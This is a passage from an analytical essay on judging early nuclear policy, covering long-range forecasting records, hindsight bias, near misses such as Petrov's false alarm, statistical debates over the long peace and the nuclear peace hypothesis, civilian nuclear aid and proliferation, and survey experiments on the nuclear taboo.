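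At 25 years, the specialists on proliferation scored 0.05, the other participants 0.08 and the base rate 0.10 (lower is better). For the countries that did get the bomb, the specialists gave an average chance of 72 percent and the others 52 percent. For those that did not, the specialists gave 9 percent and the others 13 percent, so the specialists were not simply predicting proliferation everywhere. On borders, specialists and other participants both scored 0.15, slightly better than the base rate's 0.17.

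These figures are impressive for 25 years, but they depend largely on the only three countries that became declared nuclear powers in that period, India, Pakistan and North Korea. A forecaster who understood those three well would have achieved most of this accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, which they describe as loading the methodological dice. The specialists also gave Iran an average chance of 52 percent, but it had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. Counting Iran as a success would not have erased their lead. But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, that the lead would have vanished quickly if an Iranian bomb had set off a long chain of others.

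The same reply includes a plausible explanation, suggested by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, of why knowledge helped with forecasts about bombs but not with forecasts about borders. A country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and its leaders must want one badly enough to accept the costs. An expert can check these conditions country by country. Borders change in many different ways, and knowing about Quebec does not help an expert much in forecasting what will happen in Eritrea. The atomic predictions of 1945 fit this explanation fairly well. Whether the Soviet Union could build a bomb was a question an expert could break into parts, though many experts did this badly. The question of how Stalin would respond to a generous offer was much more like a question about borders.

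Long-range forecasts of other slow trends can also be accurate. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual number was a little over 6.1 billion. But many old forecasts are too vague to score, or depend on figures that nobody kept collecting, so it is hard to say how typical this success is.

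### Forecasts of nuclear war and of AI

In 1997 Tetlock's participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave average chances of 5 percent within ten years and 11 percent within 25, and the others gave 13 and 18 percent. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists got better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. Tetlock and colleagues concede that we can never know whether the true yearly risk was 5 percent and we were lucky, or whether it was a billion times smaller.

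The two groups nearly agreed about the longer run. Both put the chance at about 30 percent within 50 years and 40 percent within a century. The specialists' four figures were more consistent with one another, all corresponding to a steady risk of between 0.5 and 0.7 percent a year. The other group's ten-year figure implies a yearly risk of about 1.4 percent, but its figure for the century implies only about 0.5 percent. Consistency is a good sign in a forecaster, but it doesn't make the risk estimate right. Beliefs about the past also strongly influenced the forecasts. Participants who thought deterrence was fragile remembered more close calls in the Cold War and expected more danger in the next hundred years. Nothing that happened between 1997 and 2022 could show whether they were right.

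Forecasts about AI have run into the same difficulty. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records on short-range questions) debate threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The organizers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's mind much.

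In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament in 2022, scored the questions that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI. On average, the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems reached it that July. The results were little help in deciding whom to believe about the rest of the century, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and people who did well on them were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

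### How hindsight distorts the record

Anyone who judges the forecasts of 1945 today already knows what happened, and this makes the outcome seem easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes was, given those facts. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory an average chance of 34 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Telling another group that the Gurkhas had won raised the average chance of a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still could not ignore it.

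People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Richard Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. They later asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower chances to things they believed had not. Of those asked three to six months afterwards, 84 percent showed this bias.

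Truman may have done something similar. According to War on the Rocks, he had thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, yet in September 1949 he told the public that such a development was to be expected, though a president has other reasons for not sounding surprised. Oppenheimer could less easily revise his forecast because he had put it in a letter. At a hearing in 1954, he had to answer for having written in 1948 that he expected no Soviet bomb for a long time, and he called this "a bad guess."

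Written forecasts from the time are the best protection against hindsight, which is why the Franck Report is valuable. But hindsight also affects which documents people read. Historians return to Franck's group because its estimate was good, and few people look up the forecasts of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected a Soviet bomb in the mid to late 1950s. With enough forecasters, someone will be right by luck. An adviser in 1945 had both kinds of forecast and no way of knowing which would prove accurate.

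### Forecasting an event and forecasting what a policy will change

Even an excellent record of predicting events would not show how well forecasters can predict a policy's effects. The political scientist Paul Poast raised this problem in his comment on the 25-year study. As Tetlock and colleagues summarize his point, officials might like to know that Iran has a 30 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power, but they would find it far more useful to know how much lifting sanctions, or threatening an attack, would change that figure. Estimating that change means comparing the probability of the event with the policy to its probability without it.

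Suppose two advisers to Truman in September 1945 both think an arms race has a 90 percent chance of happening if he makes no offer to Moscow. One thinks an offer would lower the chance to 50 percent, and the other thinks it would lower it only to 88 percent, so they disagree about whether the offer is worth making. Truman makes no offer, the race begins, and each adviser gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. The score can't distinguish between them, because they disagreed only about what would happen if Truman made an offer.

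The same problem affects warnings that people act on. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine countries had them. Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, or his warning may have helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which then prevented the spread he feared. Either explanation is consistent with a count of nine, so we can't tell from the count whether the treaty did any good.

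Researchers can score forecasts of a policy's effects if the same choice comes up many times and governments choose differently. Forecasters could predict the results under each policy, and researchers could compare the predicted differences between policies with the differences in average outcomes, provided that the governments choosing each policy were alike in other important ways. Sanctions and offers of civilian reactors have come up often enough to make this worth trying, but an offer to share control of the first atomic bombs could come up only once.

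## Statistical studies of nuclear weapons, war and proliferation

One way to judge the atomic policies is to count what has happened since 1945, which might seem safer than guessing how Stalin would have answered an offer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and the great powers have not fought another war on the scale of the two world wars. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The alternate histories and possible futures of nuclear weapons* (2024), Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear policy, describes how people disagree about this record. Some credit the weapons with preventing a third world war, while others think the world has been lucky, given how often nuclear war seemed close.

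Both could be right, because the same weapons could have prevented several wars while creating a risk of a much worse one. Nobody can observe how likely the weapons made a nuclear war or how many other wars they prevented, but some data bear on both questions.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

As the argument over Russell's proposal showed, eighty years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. The table adds other rates. Its last column shows how many years without a nuclear war would favor a risk of 0.1 percent over the rate in that row by twenty to one, which is fairly strong evidence.

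| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one | Years needed to favor 0.1 percent by twenty to one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.92 | |
| 0.5 percent | 0.67 | about 750 |
| 1 percent | 0.45 | about 330 |
| 2 percent | 0.20 | about 155 |
| 5 percent | 0.02 | about 60 |

The record is good evidence against a risk as high as 5 percent a year. It is much less informative about lower rates, such as those implied by the forecasts of Tetlock's proliferation specialists. We would have to wait another 250 years for strong evidence in favor of 0.1 percent over 1 percent.

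The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same every year, which it surely wasn't. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two. If the lower figure was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as forty years at 1 percent a year.

Another problem, raised by Gwern, is that only survivors can look back. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone able to study the record, one can argue that the record is no evidence about the risk. One can also argue that it is still evidence of low risk, because survival was more likely if the risk was low.

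A nuclear war in 1962 would have left many people alive, so the size of the problem depends on how many would later have looked back. Suppose that a war would have halved that number, and that we count ourselves as a random member of everyone who might have looked back. The evidence for 0.1 percent over 1 percent then falls from about 2.1:1 to about 1.6:1. If a war would have left only a tenth as many people to look back, the ratio falls to 1.1:1, which is almost no evidence either way.

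The claim that the world has been lucky can mean that history since 1945 went better than the average outcome or better than the most likely one. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Robichaud, pointed out that if that history were replayed many times, most replays might contain no large nuclear war, but the average death toll would still be terrible because of the few that did. Robichaud guessed that the most common outcome would be a small use of nuclear weapons that did not escalate. If he is right, the world has been lucky in both senses.

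### Near misses

There has been no nuclear war to study, so people who want to estimate the risk of one often look at occasions when it seemed close. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's captain was out of contact with Moscow and reportedly ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. Much of this story comes from one crew member's recollections decades later, and other veterans of the mission have doubted parts of it.

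The other famous case occurred on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning center when a new satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. His job was to judge whether the attack was real and pass the warning up the chain of command. He knew the system was prone to error, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

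These incidents add information to a count of zero wars because they show how a nuclear war might have started. But using them to estimate the probability of war requires guessing what would have happened next. Suppose one analyst thinks half of all officers in Petrov's position would have passed on the warning, their superiors had a 20 percent chance of believing it, and the leadership then had a 20 percent chance of launching. The chance of war is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent. Another analyst who puts the three chances at 90, 50 and 50 percent gets 22.5 percent. Both sets of guesses seem reasonable. Robichaud, who admires Petrov's decision, says he doesn't know what the odds were.

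People who took part in the crisis disagree just as much. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the risk in October 1962 might have been as large as one in a hundred, which is at most a thirtieth of Kennedy's estimate.

Because aircraft have sometimes collided, investigators can work out how many near misses there usually are for each collision and use near misses to estimate the danger. There has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so nobody knows how many false alarms to expect for each war. A list of twenty serious incidents would look the same whether each had a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance of leading to war, but the chance of avoiding war in all twenty would be only 12 percent in the first case and 82 percent in the second.

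Experts also disagree about what an averted accident shows. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan collected many little-known American incidents and argued that the safeguards were much less reliable than officials believed. A more optimistic reader can see the same incidents as tests that the safeguards passed. Petrov's false alarm fits both readings, since the equipment failed and a person caught the failure. Choosing between them is harder because the decision depended on who was on duty that night.

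Even deciding what to count is hard. According to the Nautilus Institute, media reports suggested that Russian leaders made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were frightening remarks with no change in the readiness of Russian forces. In the autumn of 2022, however, there was evidence that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of a nuclear weapon. An analyst could therefore record either 135 incidents in those three years or only one. Counts based on archives can also be too low or too high, because governments hide some incidents and witnesses may exaggerate others.

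### Whether the long peace could be chance

The historian John Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "long peace". If nuclear weapons prevented wars, there should have been fewer large wars than before, and there were. Statisticians disagree about whether the drop is bigger than chance would produce.

Enormous wars are rare, but much less rare than they would be if war sizes followed a bell curve. In the 1940s and 1950s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law, in which the number of wars falls by a constant factor each time the size goes up tenfold. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) fitted this law to 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. He estimated that among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, a war ten times as large is about 30 percent as common. Under this law, a long run of fairly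 small wars can happen by chance, and a single war can then kill more people than all the others together.

Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625 deaths. There were 19 of these from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether this could be luck, he kept the actual starting date of every war but gave each one a size drawn at random from the whole list. He repeated this many times, and 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars.

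This procedure counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record, which sensibly allows for people having noticed the long peace before they tested it. The 62 percent means that an unchanging process would often produce such a quiet period, not that there is a 62 percent chance that nothing changed in 1945. Clauset accepts that the underlying danger may have fallen, though not dramatically. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years to become statistically distinguishable from luck, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all. He told Nautilus that a model with information on who was fighting, where and why might shorten the wait.

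*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) applied a different method to almost the same data and reached another conclusion. It looked for the year in which the distribution of battle deaths was most likely to have changed, using the whole distribution instead of concentrating on the largest wars. It found evidence of a change for the better, most likely in 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The date affects whether the bomb can be credited with the change. A break in 1945 fits Hiroshima, and one in 1950 fits both the first Soviet test and the Korean War, but one in the 1970s fits neither Hiroshima nor the Soviet test.

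Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, object to Clauset's list of wars. It leaves out most early wars in which Britain or France did not recognize both sides as states, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and makes the nineteenth century look far too peaceful. They used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil and colonial ones. Up to 1950 these wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate there should have been about 82 in the next 61 years, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be less than 0.0001.

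That result is strong when wars of all sizes are counted together, but it weakens when the count is limited to larger wars. For wars above the median size, about 4,200 soldiers killed, the probability of seeing so few by chance is a little over 3 percent. For the largest wars the evidence is ambiguous, and Spagat and colleagues point out that there are so few of them that the test would probably miss even a real decline of 30 percent. Dividing deaths by world population makes the decline look clearer at every size. Clauset distrusts this adjustment because population has grown so fast that almost any steady level of war would look like progress. The adjustment seems right for estimating a random person's chance of dying in battle, but much less so for judging whether governments have become more cautious.

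The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wars probably became less frequent after 1950, but nobody can yet tell whether the very largest ones did, and those are the wars nuclear weapons are supposed to prevent. Even a proven decline would not show that the weapons caused it. As an explanation, Spagat and colleagues stress the Korean War, in which each side tried and failed to conquer the other's half of the country, and also mention peacekeeping and the end of most colonial wars.

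Clauset's model allows a rough estimate of how many war deaths nuclear weapons could have prevented. It implies one war as deadly as the Second World War every 161 years, or about half a war in eighty years. Common estimates put that war's total dead at about 60 million, so preventing every such war would save an average of 30 million lives over eighty years. Robichaud cites estimates that a nuclear war in the early 1960s would have killed at least 300 million people in the first few days. If the yearly risk of such a war is 0.1 percent, the expected toll over eighty years is about 23 million, slightly less than the number of lives saved. If the risk is 1 percent, the toll is about 166 million, far more than the number saved. The historical record gives little basis for choosing between these two rates. Using Robichaud's lower figure of 40 million deaths in the Second World War would also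 reverse the result for the 0.1 percent risk.

### Whether nuclear weapons prevent war between their owners

Researchers can also compare countries instead of periods. If nuclear weapons prevent war, two countries that both have them should fight less than other pairs. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) tested this with a regression, which estimates how one factor changes the odds of an event while holding other measured factors constant. Each observation was one pair of countries in one year. The odds of war dropped steeply when both countries had the bomb but rose when only one did. Nuclear pairs also took more risks in smaller disputes. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which two countries confident of avoiding nuclear war may feel freer to fight in other ways.

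In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) repeated an earlier analysis that implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight than other pairs. In an earlier article about the work, Bell and Miller (2013) attributed the 2.7 million figure to a computational error.

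*Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) gives raw numbers that show how such an error could happen. Pairs of states that both had nuclear weapons fought no wars in 805 pair-years, while all other pairs fought 62 in about 454,800. When one group has no wars, the best-fitting estimate is that war is impossible in that group, which is an infinitely large effect. Statisticians call this problem separation. Software cannot report an infinite estimate, so it may stop searching at a very large number that means nothing.

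The usual remedy can cause the opposite mistake, making nuclear pairs look more prone to war than other pairs. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Nuclear pairs, which have never had a war in these data, then have half a war in 806 pair-years, more than four times the rate for other pairs. Beiser-McGrath recommends a method that assumes from the start that extreme effects in either direction are unlikely. This method still estimates that nuclear pairs are less prone to war, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumption because the data contain so little information.

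A simpler calculation shows how little evidence there is. If nuclear pairs went to war at the same rate as other pairs, we would expect 805 × 62/454,800, or about 0.11 wars, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90 percent. Even if their rate were ten times as high, that chance would still be about one in three. One borderline case could therefore change the result completely. In 1999 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers by then, fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. The fighting killed roughly a thousand people, which is the usual threshold for a war. Counting it as one would give one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the rate for other pairs.

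But comparing nuclear pairs with all other pairs is misleading, as Bailo and Goldsmith argue in *No paradox here?* (2021). Most pairs of countries could hardly fight each other, and we learn nothing from a pair like Botswana and Costa Rica about what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb. If we could identify enough serious rivals, and they normally went to war in 1 percent of years, we would expect about eight wars in 805 pair-years, so seeing none would be impressive. But many of the 805 nuclear pair-years belong to friends like Britain and France. The result depends mostly on which pairs an analyst thinks are comparable, which can't be settled by regression.

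Bell and Miller point out that nuclear powers have reasons besides the bomb not to fight each other, including the damage any war between major powers would do and the distance between most nuclear powers. Rivals who fought before they got the bomb may also keep clashing afterwards for the same reasons. Once Bell and Miller accounted for each pair's earlier conflicts, pairs of nuclear powers were no more likely than other pairs to have small clashes. But they did find more low-level conflict when only one side had the bomb, apparently because new nuclear powers became involved in more places and made new enemies.

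Bailo and Goldsmith compared each of three nuclear pairs with a weighted mixture of other pairs that had a similar history of conflict before both countries in the nuclear pair had the bomb. India and Pakistan had more conflict than their mixture after 1990. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States. The method improves on earlier comparisons, but it cannot remove the effects of other events that happened at the same time. For example, a revolt broke out in Indian-controlled Kashmir in the late 1980s, and the mixture for India and Pakistan contains nothing like it.

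Later work has not produced agreement. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, finds that their result about new nuclear powers is not robust, but that other countries are less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes. The second finding agrees fairly well with *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009), which covers international crises from 1945 to 2000. It finds that opponents of nuclear powers were more restrained in using violence once a crisis had begun, although crises were about as frequent. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) find that pairs of nuclear powers are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflicts, and suggest that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked these conflicts. If they are right, some of the fighting may have moved to other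 countries, and a study limited to wars between nuclear powers would miss it.

None of these studies can establish why nuclear powers refrain from using their weapons. The reason could be fear of retaliation, the nuclear taboo (a supposed moral norm against using the weapons) or luck.

### Atoms for Peace and civilian nuclear aid

Civilian nuclear aid should be easier to study than deterrence, because many countries received it at different times and in different amounts. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, and the United States and other suppliers offered reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries.

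Oppenheimer and the other consultants warned in 1946 that countries could turn civilian plants to making bombs. India confirmed the warning in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied its heavy water, though India might have built a bomb without their help.

Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 for *Spreading Temptation*. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains how this could happen. Civilian aid creates a nuclear bureaucracy and trained scientists, which makes a weapons program look cheaper and more likely to succeed. People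 in those organizations may also want bigger projects.

According to Fuhrmann, no country began a weapons program between 1955 and 2000 without first receiving civilian help. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly every country capable of a weapons program had at least one civilian nuclear agreement. That left few unaided countries for comparison.

The size of the effect is easy to misread because weapons programs are rare. Robichaud says that about two dozen countries have seriously pursued the bomb. Spread over 150 countries and fifty years, that is roughly a 0.3 percent chance that a given country starts a program in a given year. If aid tripled that chance, it would still be under 1 percent a year. But if suppliers helped fifty countries for thirty years, the tripling would mean 13 or 14 new programs instead of four or five. These numbers are illustrative, but an effect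 too small to notice in any one country could matter greatly for the world.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), studied the IAEA's technical aid, much of which supports uses of radiation in medicine and farming. They found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to engage in weapons programs. The finding is awkward for the agency, which also sends inspectors to make sure that countries do not divert material to weapons.

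The difference between kinds of aid is what we would expect if technical knowledge were to blame, since lessons in treating cancer do not help anyone to make plutonium. We would also expect it if governments that already wanted a bomb were choosing the aid that would be useful for one. Statisticians call the second possibility a selection problem, and it can create a large apparent effect where there is none.

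Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 secretly want a bomb, and all 10 ask for civilian nuclear aid and get it. Of the other 90, 30 ask for aid and get it because they want electricity. Half of the 10 would start a weapons program with or without aid, and none of the 90 would. Then 5 of the 40 aided countries start programs, and none of the 60 unaided ones do. Aid looks like the cause of every program, even though it has no effect in this example.

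Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing countries with similar rivals, alliances and industries, as long as these traits indicate which governments want a bomb. But a government that wants one has reason to hide it, and no data set records secret intentions. Suppliers may also refuse the countries they suspect most, which would bias the results the other way and make aid look safer than it is.

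Nicholas Miller, who with Bell had questioned the nuclear peace, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programs had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He agrees that such programs make a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that they also attract attention, which makes secret work more likely to be detected, and make the country dependent on foreign suppliers who can threaten to cut it off. In the 1970s the United States used this kind of pressure against weapons efforts in South Korea and Taiwan, which both needed American help for their power stations.

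Miller's result does not directly contradict Fuhrmann's, because Fuhrmann studied nuclear aid and Miller studied energy programs. Israel received an American research reactor under Atoms for Peace and built its bomb with plutonium from a French one, but it has never had a nuclear power station. Its case therefore supports Fuhrmann's claim without counting against Miller's. Both could be right if training and research reactors make a weapons program easier to start, while a large power industry gives suppliers more influence. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that there is none, especially with so few weapons programs to study.

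Settling the disagreement between the studies would not show whether Eisenhower should have made his offer, because they compare aided and unaided countries in a world where the offer had already been made. Without it, the Soviet Union, Britain, France or Canada might have sold reactors anyway, perhaps with weaker conditions. The offer also helped create the IAEA, whose inspections later became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If inspections made every government a little less worried about its neighbors, aided and unaided countries would have benefited alike, and comparing them would not reveal the benefit.

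## Survey experiments on whether Hiroshima made later use less likely

The statistics cannot show why nuclear powers have not used their weapons since 1945. One possible reason is that people saw what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If so, the bombings, which killed more than a hundred thousand people, may have prevented a later nuclear attack that would have killed far more, and judging them only by their effect on the war with Japan would miss their largest consequence.

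### How a bombing could prevent later ones

The argument is that the bombing horrified people once they learned what it had done, that their horror grew into a norm against using nuclear weapons again, and that this norm restrained leaders during the Cold War, when the superpowers had tens of thousands of far more powerful weapons. On this view, without Hiroshima some government would have used the bomb later. The usual example is the Korean War. By the end of 1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had a few.

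Nobody knows exactly how many people died in the two cities. In *Counting the Dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2020), Wellerstein traced the common figures to two groups of estimates. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 110,000 deaths across both cities, while researchers in the 1970s estimated about 210,000. The *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024) for the Nobel Peace Prize, which went to an organization of survivors, gave 120,000 killed and a comparable number who died of their injuries in the following months and years, or about 240,000 in all.

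Robichaud estimated that a nuclear war in the early 1960s would have killed at least 300 million people. If the bombing killed 240,000, it would have saved more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of such a war by more than 0.08 percentage points (240,000 divided by 300 million). But if it raised the chance by 0.08 points, for instance by hurrying Stalin's program, its expected death toll would have doubled. Nobody can estimate the effect that precisely, or even be sure of its direction. We can only look for evidence on each step of the argument.

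### The case for a nuclear taboo

*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, makes the main historical case for a taboo against using nuclear weapons by comparing American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 hardly anyone in government thought of the bomb as forbidden. During the Korean War officials worried about how the world would react to its use, and by 1991 they ruled it out almost as a matter of course. In the later cases the enemy had no nuclear weapons, so fear of direct retaliation cannot be the whole explanation for American restraint. Tannenwald told Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* that the most important restraint today is that "we think of them as different from conventional weapons."

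Some of the best evidence for the first step concerns Truman. According to Henry Wallace's diary, Truman told his Cabinet on 10 August 1945 that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1948, Lilienthal recorded him saying that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Truman never used the bomb again, although he defended his decision to use it in 1945 for the rest of his life.

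The public was slower to react. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes a Roper poll from November 1945 in which less than 5 percent of Americans opposed the bombing and 14 percent would have preferred to start with a demonstration. Nearly a quarter wished the United States had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. If horror at the bombing produced the norm against using nuclear weapons, it did not do so through American public opinion in 1945.

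The economist Thomas Schelling credited much of the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo. His Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), quotes John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, who complained in 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo" on these weapons. This is good evidence that a restraint existed, because Dulles wanted to be rid of it and had no reason to invent it. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet." By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson took the opposite view, saying that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years" and that doing so now would be a political decision of the highest order.

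Schelling described the restraint as a convention. Even a nuclear bomb smaller than the largest conventional ones counts as different because everyone treats it as different, and a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons is easier to maintain than a limit on size. The convention explains why American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed without argument a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. The Soviet Union apparently adopted the same convention. As far as Schelling knew, nobody publicly discussed whether it might use a nuclear weapon in Afghanistan, even though it lost the war there.

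### Other reasons for restraint

Deterrence is a rival explanation for the peace between the superpowers, and Schelling accepted it. He thought the prospect of retaliation had made it look unwise for either side to start a nuclear war in all but the worst emergency. The taboo is needed mainly to explain why nuclear powers did not use the weapons against countries that could not retaliate, and even then a leader might have feared those countries' allies.

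Nuclear weapons may also have been less useful than they looked. In 1967 a group of American scientists studied their possible use in Vietnam and concluded that they would bring no decisive advantage, and that American bases would make excellent targets if the other side obtained them too. Colin Powell, the top American military officer during the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that a study he had requested of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops showed that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to seriously damage a single armored division.

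A third explanation is precedent. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul argued that leaders feared that using the weapons would damage their country's reputation and set an example for others. Each year without use made the next use harder to justify, which seems to be what Johnson had in mind. This explanation does not depend on Hiroshima. If a record of non-use restrains leaders, the tradition might have been even stronger had nobody ever used the bomb.

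The history of poison gas shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, people were horrified, and the main European armies did not use it against one another on the battlefields of the Second. This resembles the argument that Hiroshima made later use of nuclear weapons less likely. But horror at the first use of gas did not protect everyone. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate with gas.

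Schelling also considered what would have happened if Truman had used nuclear weapons against the Chinese in Korea. Repeating the horror of Hiroshima might have strengthened the taboo, or the weapons might have come to seem useful and ordinary. His answer was "that we do not know." Using the bomb in August 1945 could also have had either effect.

### Experiments on American opinion

If Hiroshima left a firm moral norm, ordinary people should be reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when using them would bring large benefits. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups versions of a story that differ in one detail, so that any difference in the groups' answers comes from that detail.

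In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave several hundred Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory, about 19 percent of people preferred the nuclear strike. With the nuclear strike still at 90 percent, that share rose to about 39 percent when the conventional strike had a 70 percent chance, and to about 51 percent when it had a 45 percent chance. Most people thus avoided the nuclear option when it had no military advantage, but many accepted it for a moderate one. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared the precedent.

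Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated Truman's choice with a current enemy. They did not ask about Japan itself because views of a long-ago war against a present ally may be a poor guide to what people would support against a current enemy. (In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that only 35 percent of Americans thought the bombing of 1945 was justified, and 31 percent thought it was not.) In the scenario, Iran attacks an American ship and kills as many people as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and another 20,000 Americans will die if it fights on to conquer Tehran. The President can instead bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

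The Journalist's Resource reports a sample of 780 adults. About 56 percent of those told that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians preferred it to the ground war, as did about 48 percent of those told that it would kill 2 million. War on the Rocks notes that in each version at least 59 percent said they would support the President's decision to attack, even if they would have chosen differently. In another group, about 67 percent preferred a conventional attack that would also kill 100,000 people to the ground war. The 11-point difference between the conventional and nuclear attacks with that death toll is probably the study's best measure of how much people objected to the weapon itself rather than the killing.

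A larger study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), varied the number of American soldiers at risk. In late 2024 the researchers surveyed 2,957 paid online volunteers, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The table compares this study's results with those of the 2017 study.

| Study | American soldiers the strike would save | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing 2 million |
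|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20,000 | 56 percent | 48 percent |
| 2026 | No number given | 14 percent | 15 percent |
| 2026 | 100 | Over 20 percent | Over 20 percent |
| 2026 | 40,000 | 50 percent | 36 percent |

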